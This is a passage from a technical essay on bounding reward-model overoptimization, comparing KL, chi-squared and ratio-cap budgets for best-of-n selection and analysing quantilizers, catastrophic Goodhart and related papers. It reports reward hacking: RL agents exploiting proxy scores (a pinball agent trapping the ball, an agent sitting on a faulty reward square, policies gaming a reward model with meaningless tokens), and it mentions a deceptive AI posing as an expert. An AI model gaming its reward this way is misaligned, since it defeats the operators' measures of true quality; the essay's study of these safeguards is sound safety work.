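The formula is usually accurate for long answers, because the model almost never writes the same one twice. If no answer has a reference probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 10 and no answer more likely than 1 in 100,000, the error is less than 0.002 nats. But Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose on prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", even when n was about 20.

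They propose a better estimate for those cases, which uses the reference probability ε of the returned answer:

(1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

For best-of-8 on the four checkout plans, this gives 1.07 nats, compared with a true value of 1.04 and 1.20 from the simple formula. An operator who can't see the model's probabilities can use the simple formula safely, since it errs toward overstating the divergence.

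### What each budget promises about a one-in-a-million output

Suppose the reference policy produces some harmful output with probability p = 0.000001, and the scorer rates it very highly. Let s be the highest probability with which a selection rule could return that output and still stay within the budget.

A ratio cap of 10 answers directly: s is at most 10p, or 0.001 percent.

For the other two measures, sort all outputs into two groups, the harmful one and everything else. Merging outputs into groups can never increase a divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The two-group distributions must therefore fit the budget as well. For chi-squared this means

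(s − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ 4.26, so s ≤ p + √(4.26 · p(1 − p)),

which is about 0.2 percent. For KL it means

s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ 1.40.

This equation has no closed-form solution, but solving it numerically gives s = 0.129. The first term is then 1.52 and the second is −0.12, so a KL budget of 1.40 nats allows the harmful output about 13 percent of the time.

Both limits can be reached, because a rule that returns the harmful output with probability s, and otherwise draws from the rest of the reference as usual, uses the entire budget. The table shows the same calculation for a more common output and a rarer one.

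| Budget | Reference rate 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 10 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Chi-squared of 4.26 | 22% | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| KL of 1.40 nats | 45% | 13% | 8% |

For common failures, the guarantees from the three budgets differ by a factor of four or five. For rare failures, the KL budget provides almost no guarantee, and making the output a thousand times rarer under the reference barely tightens the bound. The KL budget would have to be 0.000014 nats to match the ratio cap's guarantee for the one-in-a-million output, but even best-of-2 needs up to 0.19 nats.

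Best-of-10 satisfies all three budgets and returns the harmful output at most 0.001 percent of the time. That limit comes from drawing only ten candidates, so it may not hold if the operator switches to a different method with the same KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues describe a selector that usually picks at random but occasionally takes the maximum. Suppose it returns the best of a million candidates about 7 percent of the time and an ordinary draw otherwise. Its KL divergence is below 1 nat, less than that of best-of-10, yet it can make an output about 72,000 times more likely.

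### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL budget

This loophole also affects average scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxy scores that equal true quality plus an error. They show that whether a KL penalty limits the damage from the error depends on the tail of the error's distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

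Their proof takes the outputs that score above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. Those outputs score more than t each, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log(c / (t · P(score > t))).

If the tail is heavy, the divergence approaches zero as t increases, because the log grows more slowly than t. The divergence stays near c if the tail is exponential, since the log then grows in proportion to t. The table shows both cases for c = 100.

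| Threshold t | Share of selected outputs above t | KL cost if P(score > t) = t⁻³ | KL cost if P(score > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 nats | 100 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 nats | 100 nats |

The average proxy score rises by about 100 points or more in every row. With the heavy tail, 0.003 nats is enough to produce that rise, and a still higher threshold would reduce the divergence needed.

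Kwa and colleagues prove, however, that if true quality has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference can barely improve it. The result is a policy with an enormous proxy score that is almost no better than the reference, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Such policies exist within any KL budget, no matter how small, but training may not find one.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The tails matter in the same way when software keeps only outputs above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to the reference level if the error is heavy-tailed, but keeps rising if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Both threshold results need slightly stronger conditions on the tails. A quantilizer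 with a fixed q still has its ratio cap, but heavy-tailed error removes the reason for making q very small.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, scores for middling outputs have large, normally distributed errors, and scores for all other outputs are exact. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet selecting only the very highest-scoring outputs gives average quality, because those outputs are all middling ones with large positive errors. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

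### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The distributions of Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly like bell curves. The shape of Starling's distribution on random text was ambiguous.

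Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was very improbable under Llama. A policy that returned it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama but raise the average score by only 0.026. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart for this scorer, though the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light tail in the scores only suggests a light tail in the errors. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so an operator with a different scorer should examine its highest scores.

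A judge that scores out of 100 cannot produce an unbounded average, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But bounding a score can introduce an error. For example, a trading agent whose reward ignores the size of extreme profits and losses has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so squeezing them into a fixed range makes no difference if their order stays the same. The calculation for the one-in-a-million output doesn't depend on the size of the score either.

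### Later work on tails

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the independence assumption. If quality and error jointly follow a bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for very high scores each extra point of proxy score comes with

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true quality on average. With c = 0 this is the formula for regressional Goodhart from the first section. Quality keeps rising as long as its variance exceeds the error's, whatever the covariance. If the error has the larger variance and tends to be high where quality is low, the fraction can turn negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for instance, each extra point of score means a quarter-point less quality. Light tails alone therefore don't rule out overoptimization.

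In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur with low quality, and the result is worse than catastrophic Goodhart. As the score rises, quality falls to its minimum instead of returning to the reference average. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. The harm therefore also depends on how error and quality are related, which qualifies El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier result tying it to long tails.

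Zhang and colleagues reply to Kwa and colleagues more directly, by changing the divergence measure. They consider scores whose tails shrink like e^(−t^θ), where θ below 1 means a heavy tail. For these scores, any budget on Rényi divergence of order above 1 bounds the average proxy score. With best-of-n, the average score grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ).

Chi-squared has a simple version of this guarantee, in which the average score can rise by at most the standard deviation of reference scores times √χ². In the table's heavy-tailed case, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a chi-squared budget of 4.26 limits the gain to 1.8 points. The policies that gained 100 points had chi-squared divergences of about 100 million and 10 billion. The guarantee requires a finite standard deviation, which some very heavy tails, such as t^(−1.5), don't have. A ratio cap still works there because it needs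 only a finite average.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model, using a much stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. They raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs, to create heavy tails. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They saw a similar contrast when the policy learned to use meaningless token sequences to exploit a reward model.

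All runs used the same penalty coefficient, which weakens the comparison. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as KL, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger. Some of the benefit may have come from the stronger penalty rather than the choice of measure. The theorem limits how far the proxy score can inflate but does not guarantee true quality.

### What a chi-squared budget says about true quality

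A guarantee about true quality needs some assumption about the scorer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy score and true quality have a positive correlation r over the reference policy's behavior. Away from the reference's usual behavior, the two can differ by any amount.

The argument is easiest to follow in the form that Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later gave it. Rescale score and quality so that each averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. Quality then equals r times the score, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the score. If selection raises the average score by g, the first part contributes r·g. In the worst case, selection also happens to favor outputs with a low remainder, but the chi-squared divergence limits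 how far this can go. True quality changes by at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The original bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, (g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r, is a little looser, but both bounds become positive at the same correlation.

Take best-of-10 with bell-curve scores, where g is 1.54 and chi-squared is 4.26. The bound is positive if r exceeds 0.67. With r = 0.9, true quality must rise by at least 0.78 standard deviations, while with r = 0.5 it could fall by 0.42. Best-of-4 needs a correlation of only 0.42 for a guaranteed improvement, and best-of-100 needs 0.93. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 needs 0.81, more than best-of-10, even though both have a ratio cap of 10. An operator can estimate r by having people rate a sample of unselected outputs and comparing their ratings with the scores. (A modest sample may miss rare, large errors, which would make the correlation look better than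 it is.)

Laidlaw and colleagues state the theorem for agents and measure chi-squared over the situations an agent reaches and the actions it takes there. For a single answer, this is the same as measuring it over outputs, but for an agent the two can differ greatly. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A limit on divergence over the glucose levels reached would catch this change, which barely affects the divergence of each action. A later section covers how to set a budget over many steps.

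They trained policies in five environments with each type of penalty and compared the best setting of each type. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of those environments. "Actions" and "states" indicate what the penalty covered. In the "states" rows, it also covered the action taken in each state.

| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Pandemic control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
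| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL over actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared over actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL over states | −48.9 | −11.73 | n/a |
| Chi-squared over states | −47.6 | −11.17 | n/a |

Most of the improvement in insulin dosing came from including states in the penalty, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. The difference between the two in the chatbot experiment, 16.94 against 16.81, is smaller than the variation between KL runs. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24. Chi-squared did clearly better in a small grid world and tended to work over a wider range of penalty strengths. The experiments support limiting the states an agent visits more strongly than they support choosing chi-squared over KL.

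Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst true reward that the assumed correlation allows. Their policies beat those of Laidlaw and colleagues on worst-case reward across several environments. This is partly expected because they trained for it, but their average reward was also higher over a large range of correlations. They also warn that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there.

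### Which measure to set

If the main worry is a rare and serious failure, the ratio cap is the right budget, because it is the only one of the three that limits the failure rate to a known multiple of a small reference rate. If the worry is that ordinary scoring errors will lower average quality, chi-squared is more useful, because it can be combined with a measured correlation to give a lower bound. KL is convenient for tracking one method as its setting changes or for comparing results with published ones, but it is a poor choice as the only safety limit.

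Best-of-n guarantees a ratio cap of n without any measurement, and the formulas give upper bounds on the other two. Methods that change token probabilities directly have to compute the divergence as they go. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a capable model that may have memorized copyrighted books with a weaker one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it moves as close to the capable model as it can while staying within a KL allowance from the weaker one. Across six pairs of models, this closed up to 75 percent of the gap in measured copying while keeping the text nearly as fluent. The main version's formal guarantee about any single rare passage is weak because it uses KL, but He and colleagues show that the guarantees also hold with a ratio cap instead.

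A cap needs to be built into the method in this way because testing cannot establish it afterward. An operator with access to both sets of probabilities can estimate KL reasonably well in ordinary cases by averaging log L over a few hundred selected outputs, but the output with the largest ratio may never appear in the sample. If selection returns an output 0.2 percent of the time, the most that the chi-squared budget allowed in the one-in-a-million case, that output will be absent from 100 test outputs about 82 percent of the time.

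## Picking at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best

A quantilizer ranks every output the reference policy could produce by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from the outputs that remain in proportion to their reference probabilities. The fraction is a share of probability, so a common output takes up more of it than a rare one. In the checkout example, where the reference produces each of four plans a quarter of the time, q = 0.5 keeps plans D and C and returns each half the time. If the cutoff falls partway through an output, that output gets whatever probability is left. With q = 0.4, plan D gets 0.25/0.4, or 62.5 percent, and plan C gets the other 37.5 percent. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the same as the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it always returns the highest-scoring output the reference can produce.

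On those four plans, q = 0.5 gives an average true quality of 68, while best-of-n never gets above 63. Best-of-2 also has a ratio cap of 2, but it puts some probability on the low-scoring plans A and B. The advantage depends on q, since at q = 0.25 the quantilizer returns plan D every time and true quality drops to 52. The main argument for the rule is a guarantee about harm that holds however wrong the scorer is.

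### The cost guarantee and the optimality proof

Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, on any scale, as long as it is never negative. The operator doesn't need to know c. A quantilizer Q returns no output more than 1/q times as often as the reference does, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) · E_ref[c].

According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much damage, on average, as drawing directly from its underlying distribution, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much. If an ordinary plan from the web shop's model does $2 of damage on average, a plan drawn at random from the top tenth does at most $20 on average.

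The cost guarantee also implies the ratio cap, so the two are equivalent. Suppose a rule keeps expected cost within 1/q times the reference's for every possible cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single output and 0 to all others. Expected cost is then the probability of that output, so the rule can make that output at most 1/q times as likely as the reference does.

Of all the rules that satisfy a given cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. The cap limits the probability of each output y to π_ref(y)/q. The expected score is highest when the top-scoring output gets its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. They reach one exactly when every output in the top fraction q has its maximum probability, which is the quantilizer's distribution.

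For a formal proof, let s(y) be the proxy score, t the score at the cutoff, and π any other rule that obeys the cap. Then

E_Q[s] − E_π[s] = Σ (Q(y) − π(y)) · (s(y) − t) ≥ 0.

Subtracting t doesn't change the sum, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. For outputs that score above t, Q is at its maximum, so both factors are zero or positive. For outputs that score below t, Q is zero, so neither factor is positive. Therefore, no term in the sum is negative.

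If an operator trusts the reference and knows nothing else about the costs, no other rule gets a higher proxy score than quantilizing for the same worst-case cost. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, an online introduction, considers this result the important part of Taylor's work, since developers already use KL penalties to keep trained models close to a reference. But the theorem concerns only the proxy score, and claims about true quality need further assumptions. It also covers only a single decision, and quantilizing each step of a long task can multiply the cap on cost many times over.

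### Building one from samples

Nobody can rank everything a language model might write, but a sample can approximate that ranking. The method draws m candidates from the reference model, sorts them by score, and returns one of the top k at random. This caps the ratio of any output's probability to its reference probability at m/k. An output with reference probability p appears m·p times on average among the candidates. Each copy has a 1/k chance of being returned if it is in the top k and no chance otherwise, so the output's total probability is at most m·p/k. The bound holds for any scorer, even when candidates repeat or tie.

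The likelihood ratio at proxy quantile u is m/k times the chance that fewer than k of the other m − 1 candidates rank higher. That chance is nearly 1 at the very top and falls smoothly around the cutoff, where an exact quantilizer would have a sharp edge. The j-th highest of m candidates has an average quantile of 1 − j/(m + 1), so a random one of the top k averages

1 − (k + 1) / (2(m + 1)).

| Candidates drawn (m) | Random choice among the top (k) | Ratio cap | Average quantile |
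|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (best-of-10) | 10 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.929 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 0.941 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.946 |
| Exact quantilizer, q = 0.1 | | 10 | 0.950 |

If scores follow a bell curve, best-of-10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the reference, and a random pick from the top 10 of 100 drafts averages about 1.73. Drawing ten times as many drafts thus raises the proxy score by a fifth of a standard deviation, and some of that gain is noise. Drawing 20 drafts and picking at random from the best two gets nearly half of the possible gain with only twice as many drafts as best-of-10, which is probably the better choice for most operators. Drawing 100 makes sense when drafts take little compute. Best-of-100 would reach a quantile of 0.990 with the same 100 drafts, but its cap is 100.

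A commenter on the same introduction suggests the threshold rule that Beirami and colleagues studied, which keeps drawing until a candidate passes a cutoff score. The operator has to estimate the cutoff from a batch of samples, which adds some error. If the cutoff is the k-th highest score in a batch of m, the cap averaged over possible batches is m/(k − 1). With the 10th highest of 100, that is 11.1 instead of 10, and with the single highest score there is no finite cap at all. The cutoff also needs to be estimated for each prompt separately, because scores from different prompts may not be comparable. (In one of their experiments, Khalaf and colleagues used a single prompt for this reason.)

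A reader of the introduction worries that a very capable system could fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. In a proper quantilizer, the options come from the trusted reference policy, not the selector, and writing a plan in a thousand ways doesn't increase their combined probability under that policy. But the worry applies if an operator saves money by asking the model for a list of 100 different plans in one reply. The entries are then not independent draws, so the m/k cap is no longer guaranteed.

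### When a limit on cost protects true quality

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee extends to true quality. Carey treats true quality as the proxy score plus a hidden value, which covers everything the scorer missed and is negative for overrated outputs. Carey initially assumes only that hidden value averages at least −h under the reference policy, reasoning that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should still demonstrate it. The best rule depends on how extreme a single output's hidden value can be.

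Suppose first that it has an upper limit b, so the scorer never underrates anything by more than b points. Then b minus the hidden value is never negative, and the cost guarantee applies to it. Rearranging gives

E_Q[true quality] ≥ E_Q[proxy score] − h/q − (1/q − 1) · b.

Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the average overrating across the reference distribution is at most h, even if some outputs are disastrously overrated.

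The bound is most useful when b = 0. Software tests can come close to this if every correct program passes and the only mistakes are wrong programs that pass. Suppose 20 percent of the reference's programs pass, and 2 percent of all its programs pass despite being wrong. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, h is 0.02. With q = 0.2, the formula guarantees that at least 1 − 0.02/0.2, or 90 percent, of the returned programs are correct.

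The judge in the checkout example underrates plan C by 18 points, so b = 18. Its errors average zero, so h = 0.

| q | Ratio cap | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true quality | Actual true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73 | 55 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 80 | 26 | 52 |

An operator relying on the guarantee would choose a q of about 0.75 and gain less than a point in guaranteed quality. The bound is loose here because it must hold even if the underrated plans were the ones the quantilizer discarded.

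In the second case, no output is overrated by more than some amount a, but some may be underrated without limit. Full optimization then guarantees the top score minus a, and imitation (returning unselected reference outputs) guarantees the average score minus h. Carey proves that no other rule, including quantilizing, has a guarantee above the larger of these two. The reference's acceptable average could depend on a few outputs with enormous hidden value, so a rule that returns those outputs less often may lose that average. Among rules that carry this risk, taking the highest score gives the best guarantee. If the top score is 80, the average is 60 and h is 2, optimizing has a better guarantee than imitation when a is below 22.

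If hidden value has no limit in either direction, only imitating the reference guarantees a lower bound on expected true quality. Any other rule returns some output more often than the reference does and another less often. If the first has a huge hidden loss and the second a huge hidden gain, in proportions that cancel out under the reference, the rule's expected true quality can be arbitrarily low.

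MIRI also mentions that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. For instance, a human trader might make a small profit on average because a few huge gains offset a few ruinous losses. Selecting trades by a faulty score could make the ruinous losses ten times as likely while discarding the gains that offset them.

### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that an optimizer can exploit. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but its proxy score is its distance to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but it gets credit for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the in-game score, and true quality is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely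 and collects points.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Quantilizer compared with the optimizer | Quantilizer compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Better | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Better | Somewhat worse |

Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the methods description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. The optimizers, standard reinforcement learning agents, all earned high proxy scores but did badly on the real task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

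Quantilization outperformed the optimizers, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper, at the smallest q, so the abstract's claim that it outperforms the baselines is too broad. In theory, quantilization should have done best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three environments where hidden value has an upper limit. Carey attributes the Hopper result to the demonstrations, because the runs in which the robot leaned further forward were also better runs.

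The amount of data may matter too. The top 1 percent is 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball, and a network that has learned from four games may play badly. An operator who filters the outputs of an existing model doesn't have this problem. Carey's networks also lack a guaranteed ratio cap, because each one only approximates the demonstrations it learned from.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that used no demonstrations. Agents moved around a grid of 25 squares. One, two or four squares were goals worth 0.9 per step, and one faulty square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, settled on the faulty square. In one layout it collected an apparent reward of 0.923 per step and a true reward of 0.009. The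 quantilizing agent picked at random among the squares whose apparent reward passed a threshold, then stayed on the square it picked. Its apparent reward was similar to Q-learning's and its true reward was much higher, but its results varied far more between runs, as expected when a single random choice decides the whole run. About half the runs should end on the faulty square when there is one goal, and about a fifth when there are four.

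### How much evidence there is from language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a quantilizer with best-of-n on a language model at the same ratio cap. *Quantilization* (2024), a LessWrong reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In the comments on a Forethought article about risk-averse AI, a co-author calls training a quantilizer an open problem. That seems right for a model that quantilizes by itself, but drawing m candidates and picking one at random from the top k requires no training.

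The closest tests use soft selection, which favors high scores without always taking the top one. Khalaf and colleagues tested this kind of selection on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained the scorers on preferences generated by a stronger reward model, whose scores stood in for true quality. When the scorer misjudged the highest-scoring responses, best-of-n eventually overoptimized, and stopping where quality peaked avoided the loss.

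*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8 percent of the time. Soft selection among 75 candidate actions raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at the better settings, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. A quantilizer with a large k can lose it too, because a random pick from the top 50 of 75 candidates has an average quantile of only 0.66.

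These results suggest that spreading the choice over several high scorers can keep much of the benefit of selection. They don't test the quantilizer's particular advantage, which is its cap on how much likelier any output can become. Soft selection among 75 candidates can still make one output up to 75 times likelier, whereas a random choice among the top five can make it at most 15 times likelier.

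### When most of the top fraction is bad

Quantilizing works best when a few extreme outputs at the top are harmful and the rest of the top fraction is fine. The top fraction includes too many mediocre outputs if q is too large, and only the harmful extremes if q is too small. If outputs can score highly only by being harmful, no value of q helps and the operator needs a different scorer. The guarantee does not rule out these failures. With q = 0.01, every returned output can be harmful if the reference produces harmful outputs 1 percent of the time.

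One remedy is to cap the score at the point where further improvement stops mattering, so that many safe outputs tie for the top score. Suppose the checkout judge gives at most 66 points, because a plan with that score already makes the page fast enough. Plans C and D then tie, so even best-of-8 with random tie-breaking returns each about half the time, and average true quality rises from 55 to 68. The operator has to know what counts as fast enough, but that is often easier than listing everything that could be wrong with a very fast page.

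Another variant picks at random among outputs that score within a fixed margin of the best, rather than from a top fraction. This lets in fewer mediocre outputs but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. It also has no ratio cap, so if the only output within the margin is a one-in-a-million output, an exact version of the rule returns it every time.

### The limited-output objection

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is only an optimizer with a short output. An optimizer that can send n bits chooses among 2ⁿ messages, and a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does as well to within a constant number of bits. For q = 0.001, n is about 10. These critics conclude that quantilizers add nothing, because researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its output and found the idea unsatisfactory.

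The argument assumes that the reference policy generates strategies completely at random. A strategy that takes n bits to describe then makes up roughly 2⁻ⁿ of everything generated, so a quantilizer with q of about 2⁻ⁿ performs at least as well as the best such strategy. Conversely, a list of random strategies almost certainly includes one from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries, and specifying its position takes about n bits.

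The equivalence holds, but the danger of a 10-bit choice depends on the options. If a coffee-making robot receives random motor commands, it nearly always just twitches on the floor. Getting coffee from it takes such a small q that the cost guarantee is useless. If the robot instead imitates people who steer it with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 does better than those people. This quantilizer corresponds to an optimizer with two bits of output, which amounts to choosing among four humanlike attempts, and the choice is harmless if all four attempts are.

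The internal design still matters, because a script that sorts four scores does nothing else, while a powerful system that searches for the best two bits might find some other way to affect the world.

### Whether power and danger rise together

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) starts with a language model prompted to write as a good and capable person would. A single draw is about as useful and as safe as that person's work. More draws can reach less likely outputs, such as the best idea of an exceptional biologist, or the output of a deceptive AI posing as that biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, because log₂(1/q) bits of selection require about 1/q samples. A thousand draws give only about 10 bits, and Jermyn expects that training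 larger models for longer would be a better use of the computation.

One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of AI system, not to make generative models safer, and that this applies when the generative model is trustworthy and the task needs little filtering. The commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the filtering, and suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to reduce computation. But each round of quantilizing at q = 0.1 can make a harmful output up to 10 times likelier, so quantilizing the second model as well could make it up to 100 times likelier, even if that model copied the filtered outputs perfectly.

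Jermyn's trade-off is a worst case. Selection makes a harmful output 1/q times likelier only if that output is in the top fraction. If the top tenth contains half of the reference's harmful outputs, the harm rises fivefold, and if the scorer ranks harmful outputs low, the harm falls. The objection is strongest where coverage is poor. If the reference gets a task right once in a million attempts, selection needs about a million draws and a cap of about a million.

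Demski and Garrabrant raise a different problem. A quantilizing agent that builds or modifies other systems has no special reason to make them quantilizers too. MIRI answers that handing a task to a maximizer may be a bizarre action under the reference policy, in which case the quantilizer would rarely do it. But this depends on the reference policy. A coding agent that routinely writes programs to search for the best settings already delegates to maximizers, and a ratio cap does little to prevent such a common action.

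### Discarding the very top as well

If the highest-scoring outputs are the most suspicious, discarding them along with the low-scoring ones seems natural. Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asks why a quantilizer shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the option at the 99th.

An easy way to adapt the sampling version is to draw 100 candidates, discard the highest-scoring one, and return one of the next 10 at random. The ratio cap is still 10, because no copy of an output has more than a one-in-ten chance of being returned. The average quantile drops from 0.946 to 0.936.

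Removing the top candidate helps more when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose one harmful output scores above everything else and the reference produces it once in a million draws. The ordinary version returns it about once in 100,000 decisions. With the top candidate removed, it can be returned only if it appears at least twice among the 100 draws, and the rate falls to about one in two billion. If the reference produces the output once in 100 draws, duplicates are common and the rate falls only from 10 percent to 3.7 percent.

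One reply to Altair counters that an ordinary quantilizer's guarantee requires only that the scorer's average error be small under the reference. The errors could be anywhere, so removing the top lowers the proxy score without improving the guarantee. Cutting off the top can be optimal if the scorer is known to get worse quickly there. The reply also favors choosing at random, because always returning one particular output, such as the one at the 99th percentile, moves much further from the reference. In the worst case, all of the scorer's error could be in that output.

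Another reply accepts the cut for modest tasks such as stacking blocks, where the disasters are all around the 99.99th percentile. The cut helps less with a task like curing cancer, because a successful plan would also be very unusual. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* doubts that moving to a lower band would help much, since in most cases there are probably bad options there too.

An operator who knew exactly how the scorer's errors were distributed wouldn't need to randomize. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from a project at the AI Safety Camp research program, shows that the best choice would then be the option with the highest expected true quality given its score. That option isn't always near the top. In one example, error size varies between options, so a very high score mostly indicates a large error, and the best choices have scores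 close to the average. In another, errors come from three different sources, and expected quality rises and falls several times as the score increases. But the team found that a mistaken belief about the errors can bring the original problem back, which is why they studied softer rules.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a proxy that was exact except at the extreme high end, which is the ideal case for excluding the top-scoring outputs. An operator could look for this pattern by having people rate outputs from the top 1 percent and from the band just below it. If the top outputs are clearly worse, excluding them is justified, and the operator may also learn from them how to fix the scorer.

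### Deriving q from the scorer's errors

An operator who chooses q by deciding how much cost is acceptable has to guess at a cost function that nobody knows. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes calculating q from how reliable the scorer is. In the simplest version, which Taylor had already proved, the operator knows that the score differs from true quality by at most ε on average over the reference's outputs, ignoring the direction of the error. The size of an error is never negative, so it counts as a cost. Selection can multiply it by at most 1/q, and therefore

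E_Q[true quality] ≥ E_Q[proxy score] − ε/q.

A smaller q increases both the first term and the penalty, so the best q is somewhere in between. The formula doesn't require an upper limit on hidden value, because ε covers underrated outputs as well as overrated ones. The table shows the best q when proxy scores follow a bell curve. The error and the guarantee are in standard deviations of the proxy score, and the guarantee is measured from the reference's average score.

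| Average error (ε) | Best q | Guaranteed true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

A trustworthy ε is hard to find. An average over a sample of rated outputs can miss rare, large errors. A guaranteed upper limit is safer but can be very loose. Gillen cites an upper limit of about 16 percent on the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier whose true rate was estimated at 1.8 percent. An overestimate of that size would move an operator from the first row of the table to the third, losing two-thirds of the guarantee.

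Gillen's full version replaces the single proxy score with a range of plausible true values for each option, and assumes a limit on how wrong those ranges can be. The best rule is then often a quantilizer, but the calculation excludes options near the top when their estimates are too uncertain. Gillen has computed this only for small invented examples, and concedes that any such limit on optimization reduces capability and that people will be tempted to bypass it.

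The simple formula also works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. For an average error of 0.1, best-of-n's best guarantee is 0.67 standard deviations, at n = 6, compared with 0.90 for the quantilizer.

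## Setting the sample count for best-of-n

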